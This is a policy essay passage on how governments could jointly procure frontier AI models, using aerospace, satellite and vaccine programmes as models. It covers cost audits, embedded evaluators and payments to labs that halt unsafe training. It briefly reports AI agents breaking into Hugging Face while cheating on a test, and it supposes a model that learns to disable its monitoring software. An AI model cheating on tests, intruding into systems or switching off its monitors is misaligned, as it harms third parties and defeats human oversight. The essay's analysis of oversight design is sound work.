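The rows on price, workshare and export consent are the least contested. A fixed price still suits a data centre or a power station. Countries can still share the work by hosting sites and testing institutes, although none of them will order 232 models as it might order 232 aircraft. Governments can also decide together who gets an account with a hosted model, but they can't control who uses a copy of the weights once it leaves the site.

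### How several governments act as one customer

The states first sign a memorandum that sets out what they want and how they will split the cost. Each then sends a representative to a board, which instructs the agency. On the Eurofighter board, each of the four countries has one vote and decisions have to be unanimous. Once the board agrees, NETMA negotiates and signs the contract, so the joint company gets one set of instructions instead of four.

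Unanimity becomes much harder as members join. Suppose each government has a 90% chance of approving a proposal by a deadline, independently of the others. All four will approve it 66% of the time, but all nine founders in MacAskill's plan will approve it only 39% of the time. If six of the nine are enough, the figure rises to 99%. Real governments bargain, so a reluctant one is more likely to delay a decision until it gets a concession than to block it for good, but in AI the delay may be just as harmful.

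Under the voting annex that OCCAR (2015) adopted, founding states have ten votes each, but a separate agreement for each programme sets how its members decide. Decisions must be unanimous where the convention provides no other rule. An AI agency could use similar agreements to allow faster decisions on one project without renegotiating its founding treaty.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation, had a good rule for deadlocks. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and needed another 12.5% for important decisions, so it had to persuade at least some Europeans. But if the members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, it needed only another 8.5%, which was exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan held between them. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch for two months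 but could not prevent it if those three countries sided with the United States.

OpenAI took about sixty days to replace a shelved model. The members could let the agency's director change milestones within an agreed budget and vote only on larger matters. They could also make it easier to pause a run than to release a model. For example, a third of the members might be enough to stop a run for two weeks, while a release would need two thirds.

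None of this gives the agency NETMA's power over its suppliers, because the leading labs have plenty of other customers. The agency's main value to a lab would be a single set of rules on security and permitted uses. A lab that had to negotiate those rules separately with nine governments might not bother.

### Orders in stages

The Eurofighter governments ordered in batches, so they could stop 124 aircraft short of their original plan without cancelling anything. They had split the planned third batch of 236 aircraft in two. Aviation Today's *Groups Ink Pact for Eurofighter Typhoons* (2009) puts the contract for the first part, 112 aircraft and 241 engines, at €9 billion. The governments never ordered the remaining 124 aircraft under that plan.

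A country can also order more aircraft later. Shephard Media's *Italy orders up to 24 Eurofighter Typhoon jets* describes an order that NETMA placed for Italy alone, to replace its oldest Typhoons. NETMA also orders upgrades in steps. According to Janes' *ILA 2024 NETMA signs off system definition phase of Eurofighter P4E upgrade* (2024), NETMA finished defining a new set of radar and cockpit improvements before the next phase of work. Some contracts include options, which let the buyer purchase more on agreed terms but don't oblige it to. Eurofighter says the current support contract is worth €3.9 billion, with options for another €0.9 billion.

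Staging can make a risky project worth attempting. Suppose governments would spend €10 billion on research and trial runs and €20 billion on a large training run. A successful model would be worth €60 billion to them, but the chance of success is only 40%. If they commit all the money at the start, their expected result is

0.4 × 60 − 30 = −€6 billion

If the trial runs show reliably whether the large run will succeed, the governments can stop after spending €10 billion:

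−10 + 0.4 × (60 − 20) = +€6 billion

The gain depends on how accurate the forecast is. If the trial runs miss half of the failures, the governments will pay for the large run 70% of the time, and the expected result is −10 + 0.4 × 60 − 0.7 × 20 = 0. Labs forecast loss well but particular abilities less well, so the value of staging probably lies between these cases.

Stopping between stages should be easier in AI than in aerospace, because a lab can use spare chips to serve its customers or rent them out. But chip suppliers and power companies often want commitments lasting several years. If the agency orders one stage at a time, either the lab must bear the risk of those commitments or the agency must guarantee part of them.

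### Checking what the work cost

A buyer that reimburses a supplier's costs needs to see the supplier's accounts. Auditors check whether the contract allows each type of expense, whether the supplier incurred it for this job, and whether the amount is reasonable. On large American defence contracts without competitive bidding, the supplier normally has to certify the cost figures it presents during price negotiations. If it hid a lower quote for titanium, for example, the government can recover the difference.

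The agency's own books need checking too. NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2023 Financial Statements* (2024) gives clean opinions on NETMA's accounts. That audit covers the agency, so it does not show whether BAE or Airbus overcharged.

Overhead, the cost of things that several jobs share, causes most of the difficulty. If a factory spends €100 million a year on buildings and managers, and a fighter takes up 60% of its working hours, the auditors can assign €60 million of that to the fighter. In a lab, almost everything is shared. Suppose a lab spends $200 million testing a training method that it uses in both the government's model and its own. If the government's project uses 30% of the lab's computing power, an auditor might allow $60 million. The lab might insist that it ran the experiments for the government and claim the full $200 million, and no invoice would show which figure is right.

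The agency could avoid much of this argument by paying for computing power and research separately. The software that assigns work to chips records which team used them and for how long, and cloud companies' rental prices provide a benchmark. The contract could set a price per chip-hour and have the auditors count the hours. For research that also helps the lab's own models, the agency could pay an agreed monthly sum. It would overpay in some months, but auditors would not have to decide who benefited from each experiment.

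Auditors would also learn how much computation each lab needs to reach a given result, which its competitors would want to know. The agency should use a separate audit team for each lab and receive only the totals it needs for payment.

### Inspectors in aircraft plants

Some faults are hard to detect by the time of an acceptance test. Once workers have closed a wing, nobody can easily see whether they drilled the holes inside it properly. The United States therefore stations staff from its Defense Contract Management Agency in large aircraft plants. They review the manufacturer's procedures, watch tests, check samples of the work and examine critical parts.

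When government inspectors find a fault, they send the company a written demand to correct it. The demands have four levels, which cover faults ranging from slips that workers can fix on the spot to failures serious enough for the government to withhold payments. The company remains responsible for quality throughout. At the end, a government representative signs for the aircraft.

NATO countries can inspect equipment for each other. If Italy buys equipment from a British factory, it can ask British officials to inspect the equipment instead of sending its own people. This works for ordinary quality control, but the Khan affair showed the danger of relying on a government to report failures by its own firms.

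Inspectors have influence because the government can refuse the product. In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s because their updated software was not ready. Lockheed Martin had to park the finished aircraft, and deliveries resumed only a year later.

### Evaluators in AI labs

AI models also have faults that a final test can miss. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat in a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in selling this kind of work. But the argument is sound, and inspectors check a wing before workers close it for essentially the same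 reason.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this and promised "employee-like access". That month, both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for outside assessments.

Anthropic moved first, through a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against giving this role to firms that do other significant business with the lab they evaluate.

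METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is a more convincing choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly. Evaluators with the lowest level of access still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

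OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, another nonprofit, agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

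| | US plant inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The government | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| What they see | The plant, its records and its tests | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | A handful of models, with selected tests and documents |
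| Who gets the findings | The government | The public, after narrow redactions | The public, after redactions and without results on internal models; the board committee gets everything |
| What they can hold up | Payment and acceptance | Nothing in the announced terms | Nothing in the announced terms |

Many researchers think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them. The company had fired three safety employees, who later said they feared it was retreating from the pledge. One of them had been the contact for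 two of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Some of the restrictions could hide a finding completely. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, prevent it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz seems fair in welcoming the programme as a voluntary step by OpenAI with credible partners while judging that it falls short of the September pledge.

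Time also limits what outsiders can find. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

A procurement contract could fix several of these weaknesses. The agency would choose and pay the evaluators, guarantee their access for the whole project and release money only after receiving their report. The evaluators would still have a harder job than aircraft inspectors, who can compare a drilled hole with a drawing. Evaluators have to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet, so the contract should give them time for open-ended investigation as well as a list of tests.

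The evaluators would be another way for secrets to leave the lab. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. An evaluator who had worked inside both labs could also carry methods between them unintentionally. The agency could use separate teams and require a waiting period before anyone moved from one lab to the other. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already includes "cool off periods".

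### What a supplier gets when work stops

The US government can end most contracts whenever that suits it. It then repays what the supplier properly spent on the cancelled work, adds a reasonable profit on that work and covers the cost of winding it down. It doesn't pay the profit the supplier would have made by finishing. Suppose a supplier has a fixed price of 1,080 and has spent 600 of an expected cost of 1,000. With an 8% profit on the completed work, the supplier gets 600 + 48 = 648, plus winding-down costs.

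A supplier that was heading for a loss gets less. Suppose it has spent 600 and would need another 750 to finish, and the price is still 1,080. The price covers only 80% of the 1,350 total cost, so the government repays 80% of the 600, or 480, with no profit.

The terms are much harsher if the government ends a fixed-price contract because the supplier failed to deliver. The government then pays nothing for unfinished work it does not want, can reclaim advances and can charge the supplier the extra cost of hiring another supplier. A lab that abandons a dangerous model has also failed to deliver, even though it has done what the governments should want. Without a special clause, the lab might have to argue afterwards that it was not in default.

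### Paying a lab that stops for safety

A lab that considers only its own profit will stop if

payment for stopping > fee for finishing − expected loss from a dangerous model

Suppose the fee for finishing is €300 million. The lab thinks there is a 10% chance that the model would cause an accident costing the lab €1 billion, so its expected loss is €100 million. It will stop if it is paid more than €200 million to do so. The accident might cost everyone else a hundred times as much, but the lab doesn't count those losses unless the law makes it pay for them.

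An ordinary termination payment may be too small to persuade a lab to stop. A lab that stopped after doing 60% of the work would earn 60% of its €300 million fee, or €180 million, so it would do better to continue. If the contract paid the full fee for a justified stop, the lab would stop, and governments would also save the cost of the rest of the run.

A lab could abuse the fee by citing safety when it abandons a run that is merely disappointing, then collecting the full amount and moving its researchers to a commercial model. To discourage this, the agency could pay €180 million immediately and the remaining €120 million only if independent testers confirmed the danger. In this example, the lab would still gain by stopping if it thought the chance of confirmation was above one in six, because its expected payment would then exceed €200 million (180 + 120/6 = 200). Requiring proof before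 any payment would discourage labs from stopping when the evidence was still weak, which may be when stopping is most useful.

The contract could also keep the lab's team working to find the cause, and bar the lab from using the abandoned model commercially until the model passes the tests. The extra fee should cover only the current stage, so that a lab can't collect profit on years of work it never did. Governments might abuse the clause too, either by calling an ordinary budget cut a safety stop to embarrass a lab or, to save money, by refusing to confirm a real danger. The testers therefore need to be independent of the people who fund the contract.

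Commercial sales are a bigger problem than false alarms. If stopping would delay a model worth billions in sales, a payment of €300 million will hardly affect the lab's decision. A ban on selling the model before it passes testing helps only if the testers are likely to find what the lab might hide. If they aren't, the ban gives the lab another reason to keep quiet. Paying labs to stop removes the penalty that the government's own contract would create, but governments would need regulation to deal with pressure from the rest of the market.

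### Satellites with one owner

Governments could drop the joint company and let an international organisation buy from competing firms, as Intelsat did. Intelsat owned the satellites, while the American company COMSAT managed the system and hired manufacturers by competition. Hughes built the first satellites, and its rival TRW built a later generation. Neither had to explain its methods to the other, as partners in a joint company might have to.

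Forethought's report describes a sensible rule for dividing work among Intelsat's members. They could expect contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their firms were competitive on price and quality. The members signed interim agreements in 1964, two years after negotiations became possible, by leaving many disputes for later. The United States accepted that it would lose influence under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited its vote to 40% and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself.

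MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought also sets up an interim arrangement. The permanent one would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Starting with an interim arrangement may be riskier for the smaller members than it was with satellites, because once the United States had AGI, it might have much less need to renegotiate.

Intelsat also had advantages that an AI organisation would lack. It had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, so manufacturers wanted its orders. It could specify how many telephone calls a satellite should carry. Its members got free access to the inventions and technical data, which a lab would find hard to accept if its competitors came from the same countries. An organisation that owned the model would control its use more firmly than one that only paid for research, but it would have to compensate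 the winning lab for giving up its best product, and the losing lab would have no reason to contribute anything.

### Several vaccines at once

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to develop and manufacture Covid-19 vaccines. It backed six main candidates, two for each of three technologies. The companies and partnerships developing them worked under separate contracts and kept their methods to themselves.

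Moderna received nearly $1 billion for development and about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer, working with the German company BioNTech, took no American development money but got a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable if the regulator authorised the vaccine. These contracts let companies start manufacturing before the trials ended without risking everything on the result.

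American regulators authorised three of the six vaccines by the end of February 2021. They authorised Novavax's in July 2022 and never authorised AstraZeneca's or the one from Sanofi and GSK. A government that had picked one of the six at random would have had an even chance of having an authorised vaccine by the end of February 2021.

The same regulator also judged all the programme's vaccines. It had announced that it wanted a vaccine to be at least 50% effective, and independent boards watched the trials for harm. AstraZeneca halted its trials in September 2020 after a volunteer fell ill. The American trial resumed nearly seven weeks later, and the company kept its contract.

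Giving AI labs parallel contracts would avoid most of the problem of sharing secrets. If each of two labs had a 70% chance of producing a useful model and their failures were independent, the chance of getting at least one such model would be 91%. The true figure would be lower because labs use similar methods and may fail for the same reasons. But the governments would pay for much of the work twice, and each lab would have a reason to hurry. A vaccine regulator can count infections in a trial, but no AI agency has an equally good measure of whether a model is safe.

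| | Joint company | Intelsat form | Parallel contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments get | One model that the labs build together | One model that the organisation owns | A separate model from each lab |
| What labs tell each other | Most of their methods | Little directly, though members may see inventions | Almost nothing |
| Main gain | It could combine the best methods | One public owner controls its use | A spare if one lab fails |
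| Main loss with rival labs | Each lab withholds its best methods | The winner gives up its product, and the loser has little reason to help | Duplicate work and a race between suppliers |

Parallel contracts suit leading labs best, provided governments add a common body for safety testing. The joint company is still reasonable for firms that are far behind, or for support work like SEMATECH's.

### A contract for two labs

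Suppose an agency signs separate contracts with two rival labs, A and B. It repays their costs and adds a 10% fee in three stages:

| Stage | Costs for each lab (€ million) | Fee for each lab (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Small trial runs and a forecast | 400 | 40 |
| Large training run | 3,000 | 300 |
| Post-training and outside tests | 600 | 60 |

If both labs finish, the agency pays them €8.8 billion. It sets aside another €200 million for a testing body, which brings the total to €9 billion. But its first order covers only the trial runs, at €880 million for the two labs.

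Staff from both labs design the safety tests together. Only the testing body's employees, who work for neither lab, can examine an unreleased model, and they do so on its maker's computers. The agency appoints the testing body's head. The labs exchange descriptions of faults and ways of finding them, but not training methods, prices or release dates.

The governments own the tests, the testing software and the fault reports, and they get a licence to use the finished models through the labs' servers. The labs keep their weights and methods and can sell the models once the models pass the tests. These terms make the labs much easier to recruit, because they gain a product to sell instead of losing sales while they build one for somebody else. The arrangement is also a large subsidy for two rich companies. The governments could recover some of it through a charge on sales, as governments did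 with launch aid for Airbus.

### If one model fails a safety test

Suppose lab A has spent €1.8 billion of the €3 billion for its large run when the testers find that the model has learned to switch off the software that monitors it. Lab A stops the run. The agency reimburses the €1.8 billion, pays €180 million of the fee and spends another €90 million to keep the team and chips available for a month. When the testing body confirms the fault, lab A gets the remaining €120 million of the fee. In total, the agency pays €2.19 billion for this stage, compared with €3.3 billion for a completed run.

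The testers give B the new test within days but do not tell B how A trained its model. If B's model passes, B can continue. If it fails too, the governments have two unfinished models and a large bill, but they know about a danger that either lab might otherwise have missed.

A may still be worse off for its honesty if B gains a month on it. The agency could pause both labs until B has run the test, which would reduce A's disadvantage against B but not against a lab outside the project. The agency should also expect B to object if A has a habit of finding faults whenever it falls behind.

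The governments then decide whether A should try again. If A has a safe saved copy from the point where it had spent €1.2 billion, it can restart there and repeat €600 million of work. The agency would have to pay for the repeated work, but it could first ask the evaluators whether the fault is likely to return. If they do not know, ending the run is probably wiser.

### If one lab pulls ahead

Suppose instead that the trial runs show that A's approach is much better than B's. The agency can decline to order B's next stage and save €3.96 billion. B has already received its costs and fee for the trial runs, so the agency owes it nothing more. If the gap appears only after B has done a third of the large run, the agency pays €1 billion in costs, €100 million of the fee and the expense of winding down.

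Dropping B leaves the agency with one supplier. If A then raised its price for the remaining stages by 10%, the agency would pay €396 million more. It might do better to pay B €300 million to continue research on a smaller scale, because A could then lose the next contract. But this works only if B keeps good people on the project, and B would be tempted to move them to its commercial models.

The agency could also keep both labs at full scale. It should then pay each lab for completing its own stages rather than for finishing first, since a prize would encourage B to skip tests to catch up. Both labs would still have commercial reasons to hurry, so the evaluators would need enough staff to check B most closely when it was furthest behind.

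A might decide that it no longer needs the project, much as Dassault could manage without FCAS. The contract could let A leave only between stages, or require it to return the current stage's fee if it left partway through. The governments would keep the tests, the fault reports and access to any finished model. They would have no right to A's unfinished weights or training methods, so B could not simply take over A's training run.
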